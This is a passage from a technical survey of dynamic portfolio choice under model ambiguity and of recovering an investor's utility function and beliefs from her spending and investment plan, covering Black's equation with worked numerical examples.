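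After "not yellow", she faces the same two bets in both cases but acts on different beliefs. Hanany and Klibanoff show that anyone who considers only the bets still open must make the same choice in both cases, which rules out the Ellsberg choices. A person who makes those choices and follows her plans must therefore be influenced by bets that can no longer pay. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether a hedge should still count after it has expired. This influence also makes her preferences and beliefs harder to infer, since her later choices depend on what she could have done earlier.

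### Learning when part of the market keeps changing

An investor with κ-ignorance never learns. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, explain when this is reasonable by comparing two urns, each holding five balls that are black or white. In the first, the mix is unknown but fixed, and someone who sees enough draws with replacement will become sure of it. In the second, a coin toss permanently fixes the colour of one ball, but a new administrator replaces the other four before every draw and only has to include at least one of each colour among them. Many draws will reveal the colour of the permanent ball, but they won't help predict what the next administrator will do.

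Their investor accordingly thinks of the average return as a constant part, which she can learn, plus a changing part, which she can't. She keeps every value of the constant part that passes a likelihood-ratio test against the best-fitting explanation of the data. A value that she rejects can return if later data favour it, so surprising returns can widen her set. Because she specifies one-step-ahead beliefs after every history, her choices are consistent over time. With a test at the 5% level, her ambiguity width after N years of data is

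κ(N) = κ∞ + 1.96/√N

where κ∞ is the width that never goes away. If she looks only one trading period ahead, she puts this width into the formula for a fixed κ.

The table applies this to our investor, with risk aversion γ = 3, κ∞ = 0 and an estimated Sharpe ratio that stays at 0.3. It compares her with Bayesian investors who have the same risk aversion, start with no information about the average return and update a single prior.

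| Years of data | Bayesian, next period only | Bayesian, ten-year horizon | Maxmin, next period only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 39% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 47% | 17% |
| 400 | 50% | 49% | 34% |

A Bayesian who looks one period ahead holds the same share of her wealth in the stock however much data she has, because uncertainty about the average return adds almost nothing to the risk of the next return. With a longer horizon and γ above 1, she holds less at first to hedge against what she may learn. The maxmin investor holds no stock until she has 43 years of data, then buys more as her confidence grows.

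Epstein and Schneider ran the comparison on American share returns from 1926 for investors with log utility. Their maxmin investor, with no permanent ambiguity, held 5.8% of her wealth in shares in December 1976 and 59.3% in December 2004, while the Bayesian's holding fluctuated around 176% with no upward trend. A Bayesian could match the two maxmin figures only by starting in 1926 almost certain that shares would return less than the safe asset, with a prior mean of −6.41% a year and a standard deviation of 0.88%. She would then have sold shares short in every year before 1963. The simulation shows that growing confidence could raise demand for shares, but not that it caused the actual rise in shareholding.

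A long horizon gives the maxmin investor a new reason to trade. She can profit only if the expected premium is clearly positive or negative, so she is worst off when the estimate is near zero. After a bad sample, high returns would move the estimate towards zero. Shares would then pay off just as her prospects worsened. Epstein and Schneider's investor with a ten-year horizon holds nearly 30% in shares after five years of data with an average premium of −15%. They acknowledge that their updating rule has no axioms behind it, and the modeller has to decide in advance which part of the return the investor can learn.

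### Learning which model is true

Chen, Ju and Miao (2013), in *Dynamic asset allocation with ambiguous return predictability*, use a recursive version of the smooth rule instead. Their investor considers two models of share returns. In one the expected return is constant, and in the other it rises with the dividend yield. She uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model. If she gave them equal probabilities in 1927, the constant model's probability would have fallen to about 1.4% by 2010.

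Her portfolio follows a tilted belief. Let m be the Bayesian probability of the constant model, and let R₁ and R₂ be the sure amounts that are as good to her as continuing under the constant and the predictable model. She acts as if the constant model had the probability

m / [m + (1 − m)(R₂/R₁)^−(η−γ)]

where η is her aversion to ambiguity and γ her risk aversion. If η = γ there is no tilt. With their values, γ = 5 and η = 80, and a predictable model that is worth 2% more, a probability of 10% becomes 33%. If it is worth 5% more, the 10% becomes 81%.

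The tilt therefore matters most when the model she thinks unlikely is much worse than the other. When the dividend yield is one standard deviation above average and the horizon is 40 years, an investor certain of predictability puts everything in shares, the most that Chen and colleagues allow, and one certain of constant returns puts in 35.8%. With a 10% chance of the constant-return model, a Bayesian holds 62.7% in shares and the ambiguity-averse investor 42.6%. Part of the gap comes from hedging. A high return makes the better model more likely, so shares do well just when her prospects improve, and she wants less of them.

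These figures depend on η, which Chen and colleagues chose so that a person would give up 10% to 20% of the expected value of an Ellsberg bet to avoid ambiguity. That range corresponds to an η between about 50 and 90 if the prize is 1% of her wealth. If the prize is half as large, η has to be higher, and the portfolio problem doesn't determine which prize to use.

Without this recursion, the smooth rule generally leads to inconsistent plans. Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, study an investor who is unsure of a constant expected return, learns from prices in continuous time and cares about her wealth at a final date. They rewrite her problem as a choice of strategy against the worst prior over expected returns. For any one prior, this is an ordinary Bayesian problem, so its solution is consistent over time. The investor therefore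 behaves like a Bayesian who has shifted her prior towards low returns. The method also works for a fund manager with option-like pay, which normally encourages gambling. Ambiguity aversion makes such a manager hold less of the risky asset.

Her choices stay consistent as long as she keeps the distorted prior she started with. If she recalculated the distortion later from her original prior, updated for the data, she would generally get a different answer. As with α-maxmin, the gap between good and bad models grows with the length of the period, so the distortion that suits the whole period is too strong near the end.

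Using a set of models around the investor's current estimate creates a related inconsistency over time, because the set moves whenever the estimate does. *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Optimization with Discrepancy-based Posterior Ambiguity* removes this inconsistency by restating the ambiguity in feedback form, so that it depends on the current state of the problem.

### Preferences without a final date

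All of these investors plan for a fixed date or a fixed stream of spending, but many real investors have no final date. Källblad, Obłój and Zariphopoulou (2013), in *Time—consistent investment under model uncertainty*, start from today's utility function and let it change as the market does. A robust forward criterion consists of a utility U(x, t) for wealth x at each time t and a penalty k(t, T, Q) for each model Q over the period from t to T. The two must satisfy

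U(x, t) = max over strategies, min over Q of { E_Q[U(X(T), T)] + k(t, T, Q) }

for every pair of dates t ≤ T, where X(T) is the wealth that the strategy produces from x. The best she can guarantee herself is then worth the same to her at any horizon, so she need not choose one.

They solve an example with log utility and a penalty of ½δg² a year for a distortion g of the estimated Sharpe ratio θ. The number δ measures her trust in the estimate. For log utility this is the same as Maenhout's scaled penalty with ϑ = 1/δ, so by his formula, with γ = 1, the best share is

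φ = δ/(1 + δ) · θ/σ

and, if we measure wealth relative to the bank account, the utility that makes the criterion consistent is

U(x, t) = log x − ½ ∫₀ᵗ [δ/(1 + δ)] θ² ds

The integral grows at the same rate as the best strategy is expected to improve her position, so the two cancel.

The share θ/σ is the Kelly portfolio, which maximises the long-run growth of wealth. For our investor's estimates it is 150%. Källblad and colleagues point out that some large fund managers hold a fraction of it, and in their model that fraction depends on δ, the investor's trust in her estimate. With δ = 2 she holds 100% of her wealth in the stock, and with δ = 0.5 she holds 50%. If δ stays at 0.5 and her estimate of the Sharpe ratio rises to 0.4, she holds 67%. Both θ and δ can change over time, and she doesn't need to predict them. The true Sharpe ratio doesn't appear in the problem, so she can follow a consistent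 policy based on a bad estimate. Källblad and colleagues also show that an ordinary forward criterion, with no model uncertainty, leads to the same behaviour.

A consistent criterion can produce an inconsistent strategy. In a deliberately artificial example, the investor believes in a single model, which depends on when she plans and for how long. Today, planning for two years, she believes the Sharpe ratio is 0.3. A year from now, planning for the remaining year, she will believe it is 0.1. Today she expects her log wealth to grow by ½ × 0.3² × 2 = 0.09 over the two years, and a penalty of −0.09 cancels this. For the last year, the expected growth is 0.005 and the penalty is −0.005. Her utility is therefore log x at every date, so the criterion is consistent. But today she plans to hold 150% of her wealth in the stock for both years, and in a year she will hold 50%.

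The fault lies in the penalties, which do not add up over time. Källblad and colleagues show that strategies are consistent if a saddle point exists, if the set of models allows beliefs about successive periods to be combined freely, much as in a rectangular set, and if

k(s, T, Q) = k(s, t, Q) + E_Q[k(t, T, Q)] for s ≤ t ≤ T

where the expectation uses what she knows at s. A fixed price per unit of relative entropy satisfies this equation, because the entropy of a long period is the sum of the expected entropies of its parts. A fixed entropy radius does not, because distortions in one year use up what is available for the next. Källblad and colleagues leave open whether there is any economic reason for an investor's penalties to satisfy it.

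## Recovering a utility function when the price model is known

The inverse problem is easiest without ambiguity. Suppose the investor trusts a single price model and the observer knows which one. The observer also knows the investor's whole plan for spending and investing, but not her utility function u(t, c), the value she puts on spending at the rate c at date t.

### Spending without a stock

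Suppose there is no stock and, for simplicity, no interest. A person with starting wealth x chooses her spending rate C over time to maximize the total of u(t, C) over all future dates. She spends continuously at a rate of 4% of her remaining wealth per year, so after t years she has x·e^(−0.04t) left.

If this plan is best, she can't gain by moving a dollar of spending from one date to another. Her marginal utility is therefore the same at every date, and it depends only on her starting wealth. Call it F(x). Someone who spends c at date t must have started with 25c·e^(0.04t), so

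u_c(t, c) = F(25c·e^(0.04t))

Cox and colleagues show that any positive F that falls steadily to zero gives a utility function for which this plan is best. Let C be any other spending path she can afford. Because u is concave, switching from c to C gains her at most the total of u_c(t, c)·(C − c) over time. Since u_c is the constant F(x) along her original path, this bound is F(x) times the difference in total spending between C and c. The bound can't be positive, because the original plan already spends everything and so C can't spend more in total.

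Infinitely many utility functions therefore fit the same plan, and they can imply opposite attitudes to risk. The table gives the absolute risk aversion, −u_cc/u_c, for three choices of F. It measures how much a person dislikes a gamble of a fixed dollar size.

| F(x) | Absolute risk aversion at date t | As spending rises |
|---|---|---|
| x^(−γ) | γ/c | falls |
| e^(−x) | 25e^(0.04t) | stays the same |
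| e^(−x²) | 1,250c·e^(0.08t) | rises |

People with these three utility functions would spend identically from any starting wealth. The plan shows how they spread a given amount over time, but they never have to compare having one amount with having another, as they would if someone offered them a gamble.

A few spending plans do rule out some properties of the utility function. In one of Cox and colleagues' examples, a person with starting wealth x has (1 − e^(−xt))/t left at date t, which is less than 1/t however large x is. Rich and very rich people soon spend almost the same amount, so a tiny rise in spending must come with a large fall in marginal utility. As a result, no choice of F makes absolute risk aversion fall at every level of spending.

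### Black's equation

Now bring back the interest rate r and the stock, with its known volatility σ and Sharpe ratio θ. The investor spends at the rate c(t, w) and holds an amount of money π(t, w) in the stock. She wants the highest expected total of u(t, C) over an infinite future. Let V(t, w) be the most she can expect from date t onwards, and let F(t, w) = V_w be the value to her of an extra dollar at that point. The control equation has no opponent in it this time:

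max over C of {u(t, C) − C·F} + max over Π of {σθΠ·F + ½σ²Π²·F_w} + V_t + rwF = 0

Its two maximisations give

- u_c(t, c) = F(t, w), so she spends until a dollar spent is worth as much as a dollar kept;
- π = −(θ/σ)·F/F_w, which is Merton's rule for a general utility function.

Her stockholding supplies what the observer lacked before. Rearranged, Merton's rule is F_w/F = −θ/(σπ), so the amount she holds fixes how quickly the value of a dollar falls as she gets richer. If θ = 0.3, σ = 0.2 and she holds a third of her wealth in the stock, 1% more wealth lowers the value of a dollar by 4.5%. Adding up these changes over all levels of wealth gives

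F(t, w) = exp( A(t) − (θ/σ) ∫₁ʷ dz/π(t, z) )

where only A(t), a function of time, is still unknown.

The control equation holds at every level of wealth, so its derivative with respect to w is zero. The effects of changes in c and π drop out, because she has already chosen both as well as she can, and this leaves

F_t + rF + (rw − c + σθπ)F_w + ½σ²π²F_ww = 0

Substituting the formula for F and collecting everything that does not depend on wealth on the right gives

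(c − rw)/π + ½σ²π_w + ∫₁ʷ π_t/π² dz = β(t)

where β(t) = (σ/θ)(½θ² − r − A′(t)). This is Black's equation in integrated form. Its left side contains only the investor's plan, the interest rate and the volatility, and it must come out the same at every level of wealth. The Sharpe ratio has dropped out, so an observer can run the test without knowing it. Differentiating once more with respect to wealth gives the form in which Fischer Black wrote it in 1968:

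π_t = (r − c_w)π − (rw − c)π_w − ½σ²π²π_ww

A restriction like this is expected, because the investor supplies two functions, c and π, and the observer needs only one, u. Black called it the "investment equation" and used it to find an investor's holdings without writing down a utility function. If she decides how much she would spend at every date and level of wealth, and how much stock she would hold today, the equation determines her holdings at all later dates.

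Other researchers later found the equation independently, as Källblad and Zariphopoulou (2017) recount in *On the Black's equation for the risk tolerance function*. John Cox and Hayne Leland derived it by shrinking the time steps of a discrete-time model, in work that circulated in the 1980s and appeared as *On dynamic investment strategies* (2000). He and Huang (1994), in *Consumption-Portfolio Policies*, treated it rigorously in continuous time and allowed the stock's drift and volatility to vary with its price. Economists had already solved a one-period version of the recovery problem. According to Polemarchakis and Selden (1984), in *Recoverability of risk and time preferences*, Dybvig and Polemarchakis showed in 1981 that an observer can recover a utility function from a person's demand for a safe asset and a single risky one, even if the observer knows only the mean and variance of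 the risky return.

### From a plan to a utility function

Cox and colleagues, whose investor has no final date, proved that the test works in both directions. A plan is best for some well-behaved utility function u(t, c) if and only if it satisfies Black's equation and meets some further conditions:

- Spending rises with wealth without limit, and she holds some stock whenever she has any wealth.
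- The holding is close enough to proportional at very low and very high wealth that the value of a dollar runs all the way from infinity to zero.
- The plan costs exactly what she has. If E[∫Z·c dt], where Z is the pricing kernel, were less than her wealth, she could spend more. If it were greater, she could not afford the plan.
- Her expected utility is finite.

When a plan passes, the observer can build the utility function in four steps.

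1. Work out β(t) from the left side of Black's equation.
2. Set A(t) = (½θ² − r)t − (θ/σ) ∫₀ᵗ β ds, and put it into the formula for F.
3. Turn the spending plan around to find Y(t, c), the wealth at which she spends c at date t.
4. Set u_c(t, c) = F(t, Y(t, c)), and integrate over c.

The result is unique up to a positive multiple and an added function of time, neither of which affects her choices.

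Take an investor who always spends 4% of her wealth a year and keeps a third of it in the stock, so that c = 0.04w and π = w/3. With r = 2% and σ = 20%, the left side of Black's equation is

(0.04 − 0.02) × 3 + ½ × 0.04 × ⅓ = 0.0667

at every level of wealth, so she passes. Then A(t) = (0.045 − 0.02 − 1.5 × 0.0667)t = −0.075t, and the value of a dollar is e^(−0.075t)·w^(−4.5). She spends c when her wealth is 25c, so

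u_c(t, c) = e^(−0.075t)·(25c)^(−4.5)

This is power utility with a risk aversion of 4.5, discounted at 7.5% a year. The risk aversion follows from her stock holding alone, by Merton's rule: γ = θ/(φσ) = 0.3/(⅓ × 0.2) = 4.5. The discount rate also depends heavily on her spending. If she spent 3% of her wealth it would be 3%, and if she spent 2% it would be −1.5%, meaning she would value later spending more than earlier spending. The investor in the earlier sections, with γ = 3 and an ambiguity width of 0.1, also holds one third in the stock, so an observer who assumed that she trusts her estimate would infer 4.5 and overstate her risk aversion by half.

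The discount rate also depends on the assumption that she adds up utility over time. With power utility of this kind, γ governs both how much she dislikes risk and how reluctant she is to move spending between dates. Recursive preferences of the kind named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separate the two and measure willingness to shift spending by an elasticity ψ. With a discount rate ρ, such an investor spends the fraction

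ψρ + (1 − ψ)(r + θ²/(2γ))

of her wealth each year. For γ = 4.5 the last bracket is 3%, so spending of 4% fits a discount rate of 7.5% if ψ = 1/4.5, of 5% if ψ = ½ and of 4% if ψ = 1. Her stockholding can't settle which is right. *Forward recursive aggregator systems and the forward Epstein-Zin recursive paradigm* (2026) finds the same division for preferences that evolve forward from today. The share in stock depends on γ alone, while spending depends on both parameters and in general changes over time.

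The discount rate need not be constant either. A client might care more about the years in which she has college fees to pay, and Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, want automated investment advisers to infer such preferences. Their model has a final date T, when an extra dollar is worth exactly its marginal utility as final wealth. Her stockholding at T therefore determines her utility from final wealth, and her spending at T then determines her utility from spending. Her choices at earlier dates determine the discounting. Cao and colleagues prove that the plan identifies all three under conditions that include a consistency requirement much like Black's. But this requires a lot of the client, because her plan must state what she would do not only at each date and level of wealth but also for every value that her discount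 factor might have reached.

### A plan that fails

Suppose instead that the investor still spends 4% of her wealth but holds π = ⅓w^(3/4) in the stock, where w = 1 is her starting wealth. She has a third of her wealth in the stock at the start and would have a sixth if she became sixteen times richer. The left side of Black's equation is now

0.06w^(1/4) + 0.005w^(−1/4)

which is 0.065 at w = 1 and 0.1225 at w = 16. It depends on wealth, so no utility function u(t, c) fits.

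The reason is that these two numbers imply different rates of change for the value of a dollar. It would have to fall by 7.3% a year at w = 1 and by 15.9% a year at w = 16. The decline in a dollar's value as wealth rises would therefore get steeper every year. By Merton's rule she would then have to hold less and less stock, but her plan has the same holdings every year.

She might keep this holding and change her spending. Black's equation then fixes her spending as

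c = rw + βπ − ½σ²ππ_w

and near zero wealth the last term outweighs the others, so spending turns negative. Cox and colleagues show that this happens for every power of wealth other than one, as long as neither the holding nor the spending depends on the date. Powers between one half and one fail for the very poor and powers above one for the very rich, while a power of one half or less does not let spending shrink to zero as wealth does.

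In practice, these failures would be hard to see. If β makes her spend 4% of her wealth at the start, the plan with the power ¾ breaks down only when her wealth falls below $27 for every million she started with. With a power of 5/4, it breaks down only when her wealth rises above 6,561 times its starting level. An observer with an ordinary record of her behaviour could reject the plan that spends a constant 4%, but not the plan with adjusted spending.

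A plan that fails is not necessarily irrational. Cox and colleagues point out that it may still be best for someone who gets utility Ψ(t, w) directly from her wealth as well as from spending it. Their derivation gives

Ψ_w = (θ/σ)·F·(β − left side of Black's equation)

where β can now be any function of time. For the investor who always spends 4%, the left side grows without limit as she gets richer, so Ψ_w is negative at high enough wealth whatever β is. She would have to dislike being rich, which makes this a poor explanation of her plan. The observer may also have the volatility wrong, or she may not be maximising the expected utility of a single price model at all. The test can't tell these explanations apart.

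### Reading risk attitudes from the plan

An observer who only wants to know how an investor feels about risk can skip most of the recipe. One more dollar of wealth lowers the value of a dollar by the fraction θ/(σπ) and raises her spending by c_w. Dividing the first by the second gives her absolute risk aversion, and multiplying by c gives her relative risk aversion:

−u_cc/u_c = θ/(σπc_w)  and  −c·u_cc/u_c = θc/(σπc_w)

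Absolute risk aversion therefore falls with wealth exactly when π·c_w rises with wealth, and relative risk aversion falls exactly when π·c_w/c rises. These are rearranged versions of Cox and colleagues' criteria. Absolute risk aversion falls if, as she gets richer, she holds more stock and spends at least as large a share of each additional dollar.

The share of wealth in stock therefore does not determine risk aversion by itself. Suppose two investors each hold a third of their wealth in the stock. The first spends 1% more when she is 1% richer, and her relative risk aversion is 4.5. The second spends only 0.5% more. Marginal utility falls by 4.5% for both, but the second investor's spending rises half as much, so her relative risk aversion is 9. Risk aversion also need not move in one direction. Cox and colleagues construct a plan, roughly proportional to wealth for the very poor and the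 very rich but not in between, for which absolute risk aversion falls, then rises, then falls again.

The theorem also extends to people who want to spend only up to some maximum. In one example, an investor with wealth w holds π = w(1 − w) in stock, where w = 1 is the wealth at which interest alone pays for everything she wants to buy. She sells her stock as her wealth approaches that level, and her wealth never exceeds it. Her absolute risk aversion rises without limit as she approaches w = 1, and her utility is flat above her maximum spending.

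### Learning from a single history

Few observers know an investor's whole plan, but Dybvig and Rogers showed in *Recovery of preferences from observed wealth in a single realization* that one path of her wealth can be enough to recover her utility function. They assumed that the investor cares only about her wealth at a final date and that the observer knows the probability distribution of returns. They proved the result for a model in which the price moves up or down by a fixed step each period and for a family of continuous-time models.

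In continuous time, with constant r, σ and θ, a single path suffices because it shows how her holding depends on her wealth. The change in her wealth when the stock moves gives her current holding, and the change in that holding when the stock moves gives its first derivative with respect to wealth. Repeating this gives the higher derivatives. The holding is a smooth enough function of wealth that its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere. With real data an observer can estimate only the first one or two derivatives. Even so, Dybvig and Rogers' simulations suggest that five years of noisy monthly observations of a single portfolio contain useful information about preferences.

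How precise that information can be depends on how far away the final date is. Without spending, and with wealth measured in present value, Black's equation becomes

R_t + ½θ²R²R_ww = 0

where R = σπ/θ is the investor's risk tolerance, the inverse of the absolute risk aversion of V. Källblad and Zariphopoulou study this version. They show that if one investor is at least as risk-tolerant as another at every level of final wealth, she is also at least as risk-tolerant at every earlier date, so she never holds less stock at the same wealth.

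They also turn the equation into the heat equation, which describes how warmth spreads along a rod. Just as hot and cold spots even out over time, peculiarities in an investor's final preferences fade from her holdings the further back one goes from the final date. Suppose the relative risk aversion of our investor's final utility function is not exactly 3 but wavers around it, with one full wave each time wealth nearly triples. With θ = 0.3, the waves in her holdings shrink to about 17% of their original size ten years before the end, and to about 1% 25 years before the end. An observer who sees her only when she is young would have to undo this shrinkage to recover the waves, which would magnify any error in the data by the same factor. Her average risk aversion does not fade, so it is much easier to estimate.

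### Utility that changes with events

All of these results require a utility function that may depend on the date but not on what has happened in the market. El Karoui and Mrad (2021), in *Recover Dynamic Utility from Observable Process*, drop this requirement. Their observer knows a person's initial utility function u and the wealth X(t, x) she would have at each date t, in every state of the world, if she started with x. They look for later utility functions U(t, z) for which the expected utility of her observed wealth always equals u(x), its utility today.

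The method tracks the marginal utility of a person's observed wealth X(t, x) over time. Roughly, a utility U that fits the observed wealth exists if there is a positive process Y(t, y), starting from y and increasing in it, such that the product X(t, x)·Y(t, y) never rises on average, and stays level on average when y = u′(x). In the simplest case, the person's wealth never changes, and U fits if and only if marginal utility at each level of wealth stays the same on average. Very many random utilities have that property.

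Suppose our investor spends nothing and always keeps a third of her wealth in the stock. Her wealth is then x·X(t), where X(t) is the value of one dollar invested this way. Taking Y = yZ, with Z the pricing kernel again, gives

U_z(t, z) = Z(t)·u′(z/X(t))

This works for any starting utility function u. If u has a risk aversion of 4.5, the random parts of Z and X cancel, and her utility changes only by a factor that depends on the date. If u has a risk aversion of 3, the formula becomes

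U_z(t, z) = z^(−3)·e^(0.048t − 0.1B(t))

El Karoui and Mrad require utility to be positive, which rules out power utility with γ of 1 or more, but one can check directly that the construction works here. Her plan is therefore consistent with a γ of 3, provided a dollar is worth more to her after the stock has done badly.

An observer can exclude such cases by restricting how utility may change. In *Portfolio choice under space-time monotone performance criteria*, Musiela and Zariphopoulou (2009) use utilities that only decrease over time and calibrate them to an investor's stated investment targets. In our market, with power utility, an investor who asks for average growth of 4% a year has to hold a third of her wealth in the stock, which again gives a γ of 4.5.

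Apart from a term that depends only on the date, the factor e^(−0.1B(t)) is also the likelihood ratio of a price model with a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 to one with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3. An investor with γ = 3 who values money more after bad returns therefore makes the same choices as one with γ = 3 and a fixed utility function who believes that the stock's expected return is 6% rather than 8%.

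## Recovering a utility function and a belief together

An observer rarely knows which price model an investor believes in, and so has to infer both her belief and her utility function from her choices. This is difficult because expecting high returns and having low risk aversion can lead to the same holding.

### Two states and one choice

Suppose next year has two possible states, and a claim to a dollar costs the same in each. An investor divides her money so that she will have 1.2 in the first state and 0.8 in the second. Let p be the probability she gives to the first state. If this is her best choice, she gains nothing by moving a little money from one state to the other, so

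p·u′(1.2) = (1 − p)·u′(0.8)

With power utility this becomes p/(1 − p) = 1.5^γ. If she has log utility (γ = 1), the odds are 1.5 and her belief is 0.60. If γ = 2, the odds are 2.25 and her belief is 0.69. Both explanations fit perfectly, and so does γ = 5 with a belief of 0.88. Any utility function with falling marginal utility fits for some p above one half, so the observer learns only that she thinks the first state is more likely.

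Her choices at other levels of wealth don't help if the prices stay the same. With power utility, she always has 1.5 times as much in the first state as in the second, whichever explanation is true. More generally, if a utility function and a belief fit her choices, raising the marginal utility and the odds to the same positive power a gives another pair that fits, because the condition above still holds at every level of wealth.

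### What a whole plan reveals

Cox and colleagues asked what an observer can learn about the investor's price model from her whole plan for spending and investing. The plan has to satisfy Black's equation, the consistency condition between the two. For a plan that does not depend on the date, the condition is that

(c − rw)/π + ½σ²π_w

has the same value at every level of wealth w, where c is her spending and π is the amount she holds in stock.

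The volatility σ appears in this expression, so the observer can solve for it. Take the plan with holdings of ⅓w^(3/4) and spending adjusted to satisfy Black's equation. At w = 1 she spends 4% of her wealth, and the first term is 0.06. At w = 16 she spends 3.04%, and it is 0.0625. The slope π_w is 0.25 at w = 1 and 0.125 at w = 16. The two values of the expression are equal only if

0.06 + 0.125σ² = 0.0625 + 0.0625σ²

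which gives σ² = 0.04, or a volatility of 20%. This is the volatility she believes in, whether or not it is the true one. The calculation is very sensitive to errors, though. If the observer recorded her spending at w = 16 as 3.1% of her wealth, the answer would be 31%.

The method fails if she always holds the same share φ of her wealth in stock. The volatility term is then ½σ²φ at every level of wealth, so every volatility passes the test.

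The Sharpe ratio θ does not appear in Black's equation, so the plan cannot reveal it. Cox and colleagues show how to replace it. Suppose the plan is best for an investor with utility u who believes in a Sharpe ratio of θ. Then it is also best for one who believes in another positive Sharpe ratio θ̂ and has the marginal utility

û_c(t, c) = [e^(−μt)·u_c(t, c)]^(θ̂/θ)

where μ = ½θ(θ − θ̂) + r(θ/θ̂ − 1), provided her expected utility is finite.

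The argument from the two-state example also applies here. An investor spends until her marginal utility is proportional to the pricing kernel, which is the price of a dollar in a state divided by the probability she gives to that state. The market fixes the prices, so changing her belief changes the kernel. When the interest rate, volatility and Sharpe ratio are constant, the kernel under one belief is a power of the kernel under the other, apart from a factor that depends on the date. Raising her marginal utility to the same power therefore leaves her spending unchanged in every state.

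For the investor who spends 4% of her wealth a year and holds a third of it in stock, γ = θ/(φσ) = 15θ. The belief also affects the discount rate.

| Believed Sharpe ratio θ | Expected return on the stock | Risk aversion γ | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 1.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 3 | 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 4.5 | 7.5% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 6 | 7.3% |

The four investors in the table would make the same choices at every date and every level of wealth, so the observer needs other evidence to tell them apart. One source is how much each would give up to avoid a gamble with known odds, because beliefs about the stock don't affect that amount. The investor with γ = 4.5 would give up about 2.2% of her wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it, compared with 1.5% for the one with γ = 3.

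### Which beliefs are possible

Cox and colleagues change one constant Sharpe ratio into another. An investor's belief could be more complicated. For example, she might expect higher returns after prices rise. Domenico Cuoco and Fernando Zapatero look for every combination of utility function and belief that could explain an investor's spending.

Let Z be the pricing kernel under the observer's own model, and let L be the likelihood ratio of the investor's belief to that model, given events up to date t. She chooses her spending C so that L·u_c(t, C) = λZ for some constant λ. The observer can therefore try any utility function and work out the belief it requires:

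L(t) = λZ(t)/u_c(t, C(t))

A likelihood ratio has to be a martingale, meaning its expected future value always equals its current value. Otherwise the probabilities it implies would not add up to one. *On the Recoverability of Preferences and Beliefs in Financial Models* (Cuoco and Zapatero, 1996) uses a martingale condition of this kind to describe all the utility functions and beliefs that fit.

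If the investor cares only about a single future date, the condition rules out almost nothing. The expected value of L at that date must equal one, and the observer can always choose λ so that it does. Cuoco and Zapatero show that one can then construct a belief that supports any well-behaved utility function, as in the two-state example.

Spending at many dates makes the condition more restrictive. Suppose the observer uses a model with θ = 0.3 and tries γ = 3 on our investor's plan. With a discount rate of 6.67%, L is exp(−0.1B(t) − 0.005t), which is a martingale and corresponds to a belief in a Sharpe ratio of 0.2. With a discount rate of 7.5%, L would grow by 0.83% a year on average, and the implied probabilities for ten years ahead would add up to about 1.09 instead of 1. Each value of γ therefore allows only one discount rate.

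The condition is even stricter if her utility function is stable over time, meaning that it has the same shape at every date and only the discount factor changes. Without this restriction, the observer can pick any utility function for spending in, say, 2050, and the martingale condition then determines the utility functions for all earlier dates. If her utility is stable, those earlier functions must also match the one for 2050, apart from discounting, and few functions meet this requirement.

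Cuoco and Zapatero (2000), in *On the Recoverability of Preferences and Beliefs*, express this as a differential equation for relative risk aversion, which has a unique belief for each solution. If we apply the martingale condition to our investor's plan, with relative risk aversion R(c) and a discount rate ρ, the equation is

c·R′(c) = 10R − R² − 450(ρ − 0.02)

Her belief follows from R. Her spending has a volatility of one fifteenth, a third of the stock's 20%, so when she spends c she must believe the Sharpe ratio is R(c)/15.

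If ρ is 6.67%, the right side is (R − 3)(7 − R). R can then be 3 or 7 at every level of spending, with believed Sharpe ratios of 0.2 and 0.47 respectively. R can also rise from 3 towards 7 as she gets richer, which means she expects better returns after the stock has done well. These are the only solutions that work at all levels of spending. The observer still has to choose from an infinite family of curves, but it is much smaller than the set of all utility functions.

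Cuoco and Zapatero prove that at most one solution has infinite absolute risk aversion at zero spending, and they treat this as a way to recover preferences uniquely. In our example, it works for some discount rates but not others. If ρ is 2%, the same as the interest rate, the only such solution is a constant R of 10. If ρ is 6.67%, power utility with γ = 3 and with γ = 7 both have infinite absolute risk aversion at zero, so the criterion does not give a unique solution. The observer also does not know ρ, and each value of ρ leads to different solutions.

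### Demand at many prices

The observer learns much more if prices change while the investor's belief stays the same. In the two-state example, suppose a claim on the first state becomes twice as expensive as one on the second. The investor with log utility and a belief of 0.60 now wants 0.75 times as much in the first state as in the second. The investor with γ = 2 and a belief of 0.69 wants 1.06 times as much. A rise in the interest rate likewise distinguishes investors who hold the same share of stock for different reasons.

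Kubler and Polemarchakis (2015), in *The identification of beliefs from asset demand*, examine how far this approach goes when the observer knows almost nothing about the investor's beliefs. The investor spends some money today, buys assets and spends the rest at a later date. The observer sees how today's spending and asset purchases respond to small changes in prices and initial wealth. The observer does not know her utility function or discount factor, how many future states she has in mind, how likely she thinks they are, what the assets will pay, or what other income she will have in each state.

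Her best choice satisfies, for each asset with price q,

q·u′(x₀) = β·Σₛ πₛrₛu′(xₛ)

where x₀ is spending today, β is the discount factor, πₛ is the probability of state s, rₛ is the asset's payoff and xₛ is her spending in that state.

The observer recovers the utility function from the left side. If prices and wealth change so that she keeps the same assets but spends more today, her future spending stays the same, and so does the right side. The price must then rise by the same factor as marginal utility falls. For example, if 1% more spending today goes with a 3% higher price, her relative risk aversion is 3. She uses the same utility function at both dates, so the observer now also knows how she values future spending. Extending the result beyond the observed range of spending requires the function to be analytic, meaning that its values near one point determine it everywhere.

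The right side then gives her beliefs. It is a weighted sum with one term for each state and weights that depend on the probabilities. The terms change differently as her portfolio changes. Kubler and Polemarchakis prove that demand identifies the beliefs if and only if no state's utility, as a function of the portfolio, is a linear combination of the others and a constant. If this condition fails, one can move a little probability between states without changing her demand at any price.

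Some common utility functions do fail:

- With quadratic utility, only the means, variances and covariances of payoffs matter, so demand says nothing about the rest of the distribution.
- With log utility, a single risky asset and no other income, she invests the fraction β/(1 + β) of her wealth whatever she believes about the asset.
- With constant absolute risk aversion and only a risk-free asset, uncertain income affects her saving through a single average. If u(x) = −e^(−x), a certain income of 1 leads to the same saving as an even chance of 0.5 or 2.05.

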